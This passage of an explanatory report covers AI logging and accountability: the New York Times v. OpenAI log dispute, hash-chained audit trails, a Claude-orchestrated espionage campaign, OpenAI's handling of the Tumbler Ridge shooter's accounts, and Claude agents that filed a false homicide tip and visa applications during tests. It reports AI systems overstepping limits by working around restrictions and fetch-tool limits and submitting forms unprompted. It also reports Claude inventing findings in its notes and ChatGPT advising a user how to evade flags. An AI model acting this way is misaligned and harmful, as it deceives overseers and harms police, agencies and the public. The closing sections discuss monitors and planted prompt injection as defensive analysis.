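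Masking too much can also remove evidence, as it did here, because privacy filters have false positives like any other classifier. When OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that even this version masks some of their own names and web addresses, which they need to search for.

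Removing users' identities from the logs matters little for a copyright claim, because the publishers need to know that ChatGPT produced a passage, and perhaps what the user had asked for, but not who the user was. De-identified logs would be much less useful to police looking for a suspect, unless the operator had kept a way to link each conversation to an account.

### More logs and a motion for sanctions

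In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. These logs could therefore show how the model behaved without that guardrail. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as "recently discovered". The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had already collected 78 million of them and removed identifying details.

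Wang also found that OpenAI's witness on these subjects had been poorly prepared, and that his answers and the lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). She made him testify again in April.

The publishers built much of their July motion on that second session. In May 2025 OpenAI had told the court that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be expensive. The publishers allege that it had already built and used such tools for an internal project called Giraffe. They also accuse OpenAI of destroying nearly all its API logs and billions of ChatGPT conversations after the lawsuit began, of compressing tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete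 chats after Wang's order. Most of the key testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion, so outside readers can't judge how plainly it contradicts OpenAI's earlier statements.

OpenAI rejects this account. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the disputed conduct as routine for a heavily contested case. OpenAI had earlier told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025, on a machine set up for examining training data.

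The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that the logs show or would have shown "substantial and systematic" use of their work, and to tell the jury so. If the court agrees, it will presume how frequent that use was instead of counting instances in the sample, which the parties spent months negotiating. Such a presumption is one of the few remedies a court has when evidence no longer exists. The case has meanwhile moved on to fair use, with supporters of both sides filing arguments. OpenAI's list of developments in the case, which runs to 30 October 2026, includes no ruling on sanctions.

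### Zero data retention

The dispute didn't involve API customers with zero data retention agreements because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. OpenAI promoted these agreements again in August 2026. Under the terms quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026), OpenAI keeps neither the prompts nor the responses of eligible customers once it has processed a request, and its staff can't review them. The exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic, by contrast, had imposed 30 days' retention two months earlier on customers using its most capable models.

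Suppose a publisher of study guides uses OpenAI's API under such an agreement, and a newspaper accuses it of printing a passage that the model copied. OpenAI can't search for the passage, so it can't confirm or deny that its model wrote it. It also can't find out what the customer asked for or run an improved guardrail over the exchange. Billing records may show that the customer used the model that week. If the customer had turned on a watermark, it might show that OpenAI's model wrote the text, but it wouldn't identify the customer. Any other evidence would have to come from the customer's own logs, and the customer has an interest in the outcome of the dispute.

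A court can order an operator to start keeping future requests, but it can't recover a conversation that the operator never stored. Not storing conversations appeals to customers because thieves can't steal them from OpenAI and lawyers in someone else's copyright case can't obtain them.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly criticizes OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. He argues that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data, and that it should keep data only as long as it needs it. OpenAI could have avoided much of the risk to its users by storing fewer chats before the lawsuit. But many people use ChatGPT partly because they can return to earlier conversations. A business that builds its own product on the API can store that history itself, so it loses less under zero retention.

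### A log that shows changes

The publishers had to rely on OpenAI to tell them which logs existed, which it could search and which it had deleted. They complain about missing and masked conversations but don't accuse OpenAI of rewriting any. But an operator with full control over its log could rewrite a conversation, and an outsider would see only the altered version. A hash chain makes such changes detectable because each record's hash incorporates the hash of the record before it.

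Here are three of Easel's records about the flood picture. To keep the arithmetic simple, each hash uses only one number from its record. A record's hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the record's number and keeping the last three digits. The first record has no previous hash, so its calculation starts from 0.

| Record | What it states | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
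| 1 | Account 5120 sends request R-881 | 7 × 0 + 5120 = 5120 | 120 |
| 2 | The output check scores 0.61 | 7 × 120 + 61 = 901 | 901 |
| 3 | Easel delivers the picture with mark M-307 | 7 × 901 + 307 = 6614 | 614 |

After the picture causes a panic, an employee changes 0.61 to 0.21 to make the check look further from its threshold. Record 2's hash should now be 7 × 120 + 21 = 861, but the hash in the log is still 901. If the employee changes that to 861 too, record 3's hash no longer matches, because 7 × 861 + 307 = 6334, and its last three digits are 334, not 614.

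Real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. With the toy formula, an employee could enter a score of 10.61 and still get 901, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different input that gives the same SHA-256 hash.

The employee can still recompute the whole chain. Changing record 3's hash to 334 makes all three records consistent, and a computer could do the same for a million records in seconds. The chain can reveal tampering by its owner only if someone else holds a recent hash. If Easel had already sent 614 to a time-stamping service or a newspaper, anyone could compare it with 334 and see that the log had changed.

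A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so depositing one every hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year, and the recipient learns nothing about Easel's users. Easel could still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit. It could also delete record 3 and leave a valid chain ending at record 2, and the outsider wouldn't notice without knowing that a third record had existed.

A hash chain can't reveal that the operator omitted an event or recorded it incorrectly. If Easel's software skips a request, or writes 0.21 when the check scored 0.61, every hash will still be correct. Detecting either error requires outside evidence, such as a customer's receipt or the picture itself. If the flood picture's watermark contains M-307 but the chain does not, either Easel's log is incomplete or someone has forged the watermark.

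### An audit trail for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 proposal from three researchers at Brown University, applies hash chains to the whole lifecycle of a language model. The researchers mainly worry that companies scatter important facts across configuration files, test results and emails. In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank can't establish which version of the model was running, what instructions it had or who had approved it.

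They divide the work into three layers:

- The capture layer consists of small pieces of software that report events, such as the end of a training run, a change of settings or a guardrail blocking a request. People add their own decisions, including approvals and exceptions to the rules, with their reasons.
- The store layer adds these events to a log that accepts new records but no changes to old ones. A hash chain links the records. Organizations can also sign their entries, lodge hashes with an outside service or let a neutral party run the log.
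- The use layer lets an auditor check the chain, pick out everything about one model or deployment, compare two versions and export the relevant records. The log can also record each time somebody looks at it.

The store layer also helps when several companies share responsibility, as AWS and the travel insurer do. A company that won't show its log to a partner can publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few non-sensitive details, so an auditor can later confirm that the entry existed and hasn't changed.

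The researchers built a small open-source Python library that covers part of this design. It records training runs and the datasets used, and managers can enter approvals through a command-line tool. For a model in use, it logs how long each request took and stores hashes of the request and the response, with a short preview if the operator wants one. It links records with SHA-256, and a checking function reports how many records it examined and where the first mismatch is. It doesn't encrypt the log.

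They tested very little. They published a short example log and described how a full trail would help in the mortgage case and in a hospital, but they didn't measure how much the library slows a service, try to defeat it or ask auditors to use it. They call the effort "modest" because a developer has to add only a few lines of code. They also write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is true only if the auditor has a hash or a record count from an independent source, as Easel's three records illustrate. The design offers outside deposits, but the library's described features don't include them.

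A trail like this would have settled some of the arguments in the New York Times case. It could have shown when OpenAI switched on its filter against copying, what its deletion policy was on 14 May 2025 and who had approved that policy. If each deletion had been logged as an event, the court could have counted how many came after its order without questioning a witness again. The trail would not have restored deleted conversations, and the researchers point out that such a trail records the order of events but not their causes.

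### Deleting from a log that only grows

The usual way to let users delete chats without breaking a log that nobody can change is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. If record 2 contained the text itself, erasing it would break the chain. The Brown researchers suggest something close to this, with hashes and redacted summaries in the trail that point to fuller logs under stricter access controls. When a user deletes a chat, the operator erases the text and adds a record of the deletion. The earlier records don't change, so the chain can still be verified.

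A plain hash isn't quite enough, because it lets someone test guesses at a short message. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before hashing it, storing the number with the text and erasing both together. If the operator also gave the user a copy of the number, a user who had saved the conversation could prove what it said even after the operator had deleted its own copy.

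Even without the text, the chain may reveal that one account used a mental health service forty times in a month, always at night. Account names are therefore better kept outside the chain too, where the operator can erase them. The remaining records may still count as personal data in some countries if anyone can connect them to a person.

Storage is a smaller obstacle than privacy. For the hypothetical service that produces 100 million answers a day, a 300-byte chain entry per answer would add about 11 terabytes a year, compared with 49 terabytes for the text of the answers. Searching old text and removing identifying details takes more work, though perhaps less than one would expect from the dispute. OpenAI's witness estimated that removing these details from 20 million conversations would take one engineer, working on it a fifth of the time, three to four weeks, plus computing costs.

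A thief who stole the event chain would learn only when people used the service, while one who stole the text would also get their medical questions and love letters, including deleted ones while the preservation order was in force. This is a good reason to keep a bare record of events for years and the text for much less time, with exceptions for flagged chats and any minimum period set by law. The drawback is that the text may be gone by the time parties like the Times learn that they need it.

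A court could reduce the exposure by ordering an operator to keep only a random sample of deleted chats and letting it erase the rest, as users had asked. If users deleted a billion chats, a 1% sample would contain ten million. At a rate of one copied passage per 100,000 chats, the sample would include about 100 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% and to test Wang's suspicion about people who delete their chats.

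## Tracing misuse to accounts: an espionage campaign and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The publishers suing OpenAI needed a court order to read its logs, but OpenAI's own staff can read a conversation after an automated system flags it. They then decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell anyone. Outsiders rarely learn how companies make these decisions, but two cases from 2025 are unusually well documented. Anthropic found a spying operation using Claude, banned its accounts and warned organizations the operation had targeted. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent conversations but didn't tell the police. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

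In investigations like these, a system typically flags an account, a person reviews the flag, and the company looks for other accounts belonging to the same user. The company then acts, usually with a ban, and decides whether to inform anyone outside the company.

### A spying operation on Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators used Claude Code to look for weaknesses in computer networks, break in and sort through the data they stole. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

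According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's advice to look for patterns across requests. Detection came too late to stop some of the break-ins. The report doesn't give the date of the first malicious request, so readers can't tell whether detection took days or months.

The later steps appear to have worked. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Banning each account as it is identified cuts it off quickly, but also alerts the operators, who may move to an account that the investigators haven't found. Anthropic published its report in November.

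### What the logs showed about people and model

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several per second for sustained periods, which is faster than anyone could type. The amount of data going into Claude was also very different from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

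In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. If the shorter human times go with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, people account for only 3% to 5% of the time in these examples, well below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The report doesn't explain the difference, but choosing targets and setting up the operation may have taken people longer, or Anthropic may have measured effort in some other way.

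The pace of requests is also limited evidence of what the model decided for itself. Several requests a second rule out a person at a keyboard, but ordinary software can send them just as fast. The operators had built software that kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. To find out whether Claude or this software chose a particular step, an investigator would have to read the requests and answers, which Anthropic could do but outsiders can't. Anthropic also sees only what happens on Claude. If the operators spent a week planning elsewhere, its logs would omit that planning and Claude's share of the work would look too large.

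Even the text in the logs could mislead investigators. During the attack, Claude kept detailed notes listing the systems it had found and the login details it had collected, but it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, some login details it reported obtaining didn't work. Investigators should therefore treat an entry recording a break-in at a company as a lead and check it against that company's own records.

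### What outsiders could check

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a security trade press article, reports that the company did so with "high confidence". Anthropic's report doesn't give the evidence for the attribution. Investigators often rely on payment details, network addresses, working hours or similarities to earlier attacks, and Anthropic may have had any of these.

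Outside security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized Anthropic's report for containing no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file hashes, that other organizations can search for in their own systems. With them, a targeted company could have checked part of the report without seeing any Claude conversations. File hashes might not have helped much, because the attackers mostly used widely available tools that legitimate security testers also use. Network addresses would probably have been more useful.

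The criticism is fair, although Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details that would help the attackers. It shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may have been able to check its findings, but the public has only Anthropic's word for the attribution and the 80% to 90% estimate. The company also has a commercial interest in Claude appearing capable, and its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence.

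### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge's secondary school, before dying by suicide.

OpenAI had banned one of the shooter's ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police (cited in Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

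The user later had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it failed to stop this one. The company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared the account with the police.

In September 2026, Mark Follman of the US magazine *Mother Jones* published the first description of the two accounts' contents, after reviewing significant portions of the conversations. In a CTV News report on his findings, Vennavally-Rao writes that the user told ChatGPT on the second account what had happened to the first. If so, OpenAI's log contained a direct statement linking the two accounts. Follman also found that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to avoid further flags, and that the conversations continued until the day of the attack.

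| Step | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Worked, in June 2025 | Not publicly known |
| Human review | Found a violation, but no imminent plan | None publicly known before the attack |
| Link to the banned user | Does not apply | Failed until the shooter's name was public |
| Action | Ban in June 2025 | None publicly known before the attack |
| Report to police | After the attack | After the attack |

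Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, how the company had responded. OpenAI declined to answer. It needs better detection if the systems never flagged the account, but a better review process if they did and nobody acted.

OpenAI still had information about the first account to offer investigators eight months after banning it. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police force, after the shooting.

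### What changed afterwards

O'Leary writes that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible in the months before the letter. The company recognized that a user could pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, method and time in ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, O'Leary writes, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

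In the letter, OpenAI also promised better detection of returning users, a direct point of contact for Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

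Canadian authorities have had trouble getting OpenAI's records. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a Canadian Press report, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked in February for information about the company's policies and ChatGPT's exchanges with the shooter. OpenAI didn't comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order. Among other things, the commissioner is examining whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including the potential for its answers to influence behaviour.

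Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI. *B.C. eyes lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Burns, 2026) reports that the province is preparing its own case over the failure to notify police and has retained lawyers in Canada and the United States. Its attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

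### An account is not a person

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI discovered the second account after it learned the shooter's name. Investigators usually have to work in the other direction, starting with an account and trying to find the person behind it. An account is only a set of login details, and the records attached to it can point to the wrong person:

| Record shared by two accounts | What it suggests | Who else could explain the match |
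|---|---|---|
| Payment card | The same person paid | A parent, an employer or a thief |
| Phone number | The same phone line | A relative, or the number's previous owner |
| Network address | The same home, school or office | Anyone else using that network |
| Device | The same computer or phone | Another user of a shared device |
| Subject of conversations | The same interests or plans | Someone with similar interests |

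Several matches together are stronger evidence than one, but families often share an address, a payment card and a computer. A service that compares every new account with thousands of banned ones will also find some matches by chance, so a person should review a match before the service bans someone because of it.

Stolen login details can make an innocent person look guilty. If someone breaks into a nurse's account and uses it to discuss an attack, the records will lead to the nurse's name, email address and payment card. A sudden change of device or location may show that someone else is using the account, but reviewers need to notice this before they call the police.

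Resellers cause a different problem because they buy access to a model and sell it to people the provider may never be able to identify. Banning a reseller's account cuts off all its customers, including the innocent ones, while the person who misused the model may find another reseller. If the police want to know who sent a particular request, they have to ask the reseller, which may not have kept a record. The travel insurer's policyholders also share one account, but the insurer is a known business that AWS can contact.

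Requiring identity documents, as China does, would make it easier to trace an account to its registered owner, but would not show who was using the account at the time of the misuse.

Similarly, GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for espionage activity that it believes one group carried out, and its report doesn't name any individual operator.

### When to tell the police

Before the shooting, users had criticized OpenAI for being too willing to involve the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger after the company disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report threats against other people. After the shooting, critics faulted OpenAI for being too reluctant to involve the police.

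The best argument for reporting earlier is that the police may have information that a company lacks. A violent conversation that looks ambiguous to OpenAI's reviewers could look much more serious to an officer who knows about the user's previous threats or access to weapons. A report also gives someone a chance to intervene before the danger becomes imminent. No one can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

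The main argument against a lower threshold for reporting users is that dangerous users are extremely rare. Suppose a chat service has 100 million users, of whom 20 plan a serious attack in a given year and mention it in their conversations. Its classifier flags 16 of them and about 10,000 other users, or one in 10,000. Reviewers using a strict threshold might report 4 of the 16 and 20 of the 10,000. With a lower threshold, they might report 12 of the 16 and 500 of the 10,000.

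| | Strict threshold | Flexible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 4 | 12 |
| Mistaken reports | 20 | 500 |
| Planners not reported | 16 | 8 |

The flexible threshold leads to eight more correct reports and 480 more mistaken ones, or 60 for each additional planner it catches. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do with a report. Sixty phone calls may be justified to prevent a killing, but sixty visits by armed officers could easily get someone hurt. The service could make fewer mistakes by reviewing cases more carefully, but it may not have time in an emergency.

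Mistaken reports could affect many kinds of users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people talk to ChatGPT about violence because they are following the news, writing fiction or trying to express fear or anger. Some people may stop talking about their violent thoughts if they expect a visit from the police, including people who might have accepted help. Scanning also affects users the system never flags.

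Child sexual abuse material is a simpler case because it is itself illegal and US law requires OpenAI to report it. By contrast, a reviewer deciding whether to report a violent conversation usually has to predict what the user will do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day.

The police can also request records. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose user data to a government without a court order or similar legal demand if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). The company received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. But the police can ask about a user only if they already have a reason to, so these requests can't replace reports from the company.

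### Canada's proposed rules

The federal government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the bill would require chatbot operators to publish any procedures they have for alerting the police to serious risks and to disclose how often they alert them. This would make a company's threshold easier to scrutinize, but would not set one. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the bill falls short of what the province wanted.

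The bill would also require chatbots to direct users to crisis services if they express an intention to harm themselves or others. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that these services could include the RCMP, exposing private conversations to police review. But *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* (McNaughton, Kalinoski et al., 2026) describes this duty as giving the user a way to "interact with a human being", which sounds more like offering a helpline than sending the conversation to the police. Operators that disobey the new regulator's orders could face fines of up to $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company worried about fines might report more people than the bill requires.

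Department of Justice Canada's analysis, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill engages. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments to the bill in the new year.

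One useful amendment would require companies to publish the outcomes of their reports to the police, where the police can share those outcomes. If OpenAI disclosed only that it had made 500 reports, Canadians couldn't tell whether it had helped prevent several attacks or sent the police to hundreds of harmless people.

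## Tracing an agent's actions: Claude on government websites

In the Tumbler Ridge and espionage cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for the people behind accounts. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to account for what Claude had done during the company's own tests and internal use, where no customer was involved. Claude was working as an agent, meaning it could use software tools, such as a web browser, as well as write text. When an agent submits a form on a stranger's website, the site's owner receives the form but none of the records that explain it.

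Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts the incidents into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and didn't name the organizations, but the names of two soon became public.

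### A false tip and twenty visa applications

On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the form and said it might have information about a murder. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, adds that Claude claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The police site had no description of a suspect. Claude left the contact field blank.

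The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been labelled as spam and had never reached investigators. In a statement, the department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that the department called the delay "unacceptable" and that its officials met Anthropic's representatives.

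The other agency was the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes an official there who said that a Claude model had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public form. The department had processed none of them. Fortune describes what is probably the same incident, in which the model should have stopped before submitting the forms.

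### Why nobody noticed until September

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Claude files the first visa application |
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip |
| August | Claude files 19 more visa applications |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

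Anthropic told the police 81 days after Claude submitted the tip. The company took about ten weeks to notice the submission and another week or two to contact them. It took around four months to notice the first visa application.

Anthropic found the tip by rechecking old test results, so it had a record of the run all along. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the wider review had begun in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, helps explain why nobody had checked that record sooner. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after tests had finished.

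A random sample suited the publishers suing OpenAI because they wanted to estimate a rate, but it is a poor way to find a single event. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had a 99% chance of missing the one that contained the tip. Even if the 20 visa applications were in 20 separate transcripts, the chance of missing all of them would have been 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

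Reviewing every transcript requires software. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier search for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached the open internet by mistake. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. An automated monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would still raise 4,810 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each of the four real cases.

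The monitor also has to be designed to detect the right behavior. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. It can block an action, end the task and alert a person. But the test in July was supposed to use real web pages, and filling in a form is ordinary browser use, so this classifier might have let the tip through.

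A monitor that knows the limits of each task would have a better chance. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to use one. But the limits have to cover the relevant actions. According to Izvestia Ukraine, Claude was told not to create accounts or buy anything, and submitting a tip requires neither.

After the discovery, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. InternetUA reports that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Turning off access should prevent another such tip during these evaluations, but it also makes them less realistic because customers use Claude on live websites.

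The White House responded that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi and colleagues note that its statement didn't specify any penalties. A company can disclose only what it has noticed, so this rule would have shortened the Philadelphia delay by a week or two at most.

### What an agent's log needs

A log of only prompts and final answers can easily omit what an agent did in between. In the Philadelphia test, the prompt asked for example tasks on web pages, and a final answer of "task completed" would have looked normal. To understand what happened, an investigator needs to see the form submission, what Claude wrote in it and what it had read beforehand.

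OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor software, has a suitable structure. It calls a complete run a trace and each step within it a span. Every span has start and end times, the trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names, such as `invoke_agent` for starting an agent and `execute_tool` for using a tool.

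Suppose the travel insurer gives its assistant a browser, and a policyholder asks it to report a missing suitcase to the airline. The assistant replies, "I have reported your suitcase. Your reference is K-52." The trace might look like this, with span 1 as the parent of the other three:

| Span | Operation | Arguments | Result | Source of the arguments | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent` | "Report my missing suitcase" | Reply with reference K-52 | Policyholder | Act for this policyholder |
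| 2 | `execute_tool`: `read_policy` | Policy 8841 | Flight and bag tag numbers | Login details | Read this policyholder's file |
| 3 | `execute_tool`: `fetch_page` | Airline's claim page | Blank form with a sample value of €900 | Insurer's list of airlines | Read public pages |
| 4 | `execute_tool`: `submit_form` | Flight, bag tag, value of €900 | "Claim K-52 received" | Flight and tag from span 2, value from span 3 | Submit forms after the policyholder approves |

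The trace shows two problems that aren't apparent from the reply: the assistant copied the suitcase's value from the airline's sample, and no span records the policyholder approving the form. An investigator can now tell the airline which part of the claim is wrong.

OpenTelemetry has standard attributes for a tool's arguments and result, but recording them is optional because they can contain private information. If the insurer leaves them out, the trace will show when the assistant submitted a form but not what it wrote. The insurer would define its own attributes for the last two columns. A cloud invocation log can't supply the whole trace, because the insurer's own software runs the browser.

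The trace also shows only part of an action's effect outside the system. "Claim K-52 received" means that the airline's website accepted the form. The insurer would have to ask the airline whether it then paid €900, rejected the claim or suspected fraud. Similarly, Anthropic's log could show that Claude had submitted a tip, but only the police could discover that it had ended up as spam.

### Tracing words back to their source

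The column for the source of the arguments is the hardest to fill in. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a June survey of 71 works, describes how to represent such sources. It treats an agent's run as a graph, which it calls the run's execution provenance. The points are the agent's steps and the pieces of content it read or produced, and the lines between them show how they are related.

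The survey defines nine kinds of relation, three of which are useful for the suitcase claim: one step can *trigger* another, one text can *derive* from another, and evidence can *support* a statement. The €900 figure derives from the airline's sample, but nothing in the trace supports it as the value of this suitcase. Likewise, the police web page may have triggered the murder tip, but nothing in Claude's run could have supported a claim to remember a person near the scene.

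These relations aren't equally reliable. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes three ways of recording them:

- The software can record a relation as it happens. The insurer's browser tool knows exactly which words it submitted.
- A person or a model can infer it later. To test whether the sample caused the wrong value, the insurer could run the task again with the sample removed.
- The agent can declare it. If the assistant writes that it took the value from the policy, the log proves only that it wrote this.

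Declared sources are the weakest evidence because a model can cite a document it didn't use. The reasoning that some models write before they act is also weak evidence, since it may not reflect what caused the action. A log should therefore record how each source was established, because an investigator who treats the agent's explanation as a recorded fact may blame the wrong document.

The survey also found that the descriptions of existing tracing systems don't report tamper-evident logs.

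### Planted text and missing steps

An agent's log contains text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. Span 3, for example, includes the airline's web page. A malicious page could include a message, addressed to any AI reviewer, saying that the run was harmless. If the insurer checks its logs with a language model, the model will read that message too.

The log should keep outside text in a separate field, labelled with its source, so that the reviewing model can treat it as evidence to examine. Labels reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a model may still follow the planted message. Having some rules that don't depend on the text is safer. For example, the insurer could flag every `submit_form` span that has no earlier approval.

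Steps can also be missing from the log. If the insurer's software records a form only after sending it, a crash between sending and recording will leave a submission with no entry. The software can prevent this by making one record before it sends the form and another when the answer arrives. If only the first record exists, the investigator knows the outcome is uncertain and can ask the airline.

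A log can also be incomplete when Claude uses a link-shortening service. A short link redirects the browser to a different address, so a log that recorded only the address Claude requested would show the shortening service and not the website Claude reached. Unless the log also includes the final address, someone searching it for a government website could miss the visit.

A missing approval is harder to interpret. The assistant may never have asked, or the policyholder may have approved the form on a page the insurer doesn't log. The insurer can tell which happened only if every approval produces its own span, because then a missing span means nobody approved.

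### Checking a tool call before it runs

The same information can stop a bad action if the software checks it before the action runs. An ordinary guardrail checks the text of a request or an answer. A provenance-aware guardrail also checks where each tool argument came from and whether that source is allowed to influence the action. Wang and colleagues' survey suggests that risky tools may need this check on every argument during the run, while a simple question-answering service may only need someone to check its sources afterwards.

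CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that the survey covers, shows how this can work. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads web pages and other untrusted text but can't use tools. Separate software runs the program, labels every value with its source, and checks those labels against a set of rules before each tool call.

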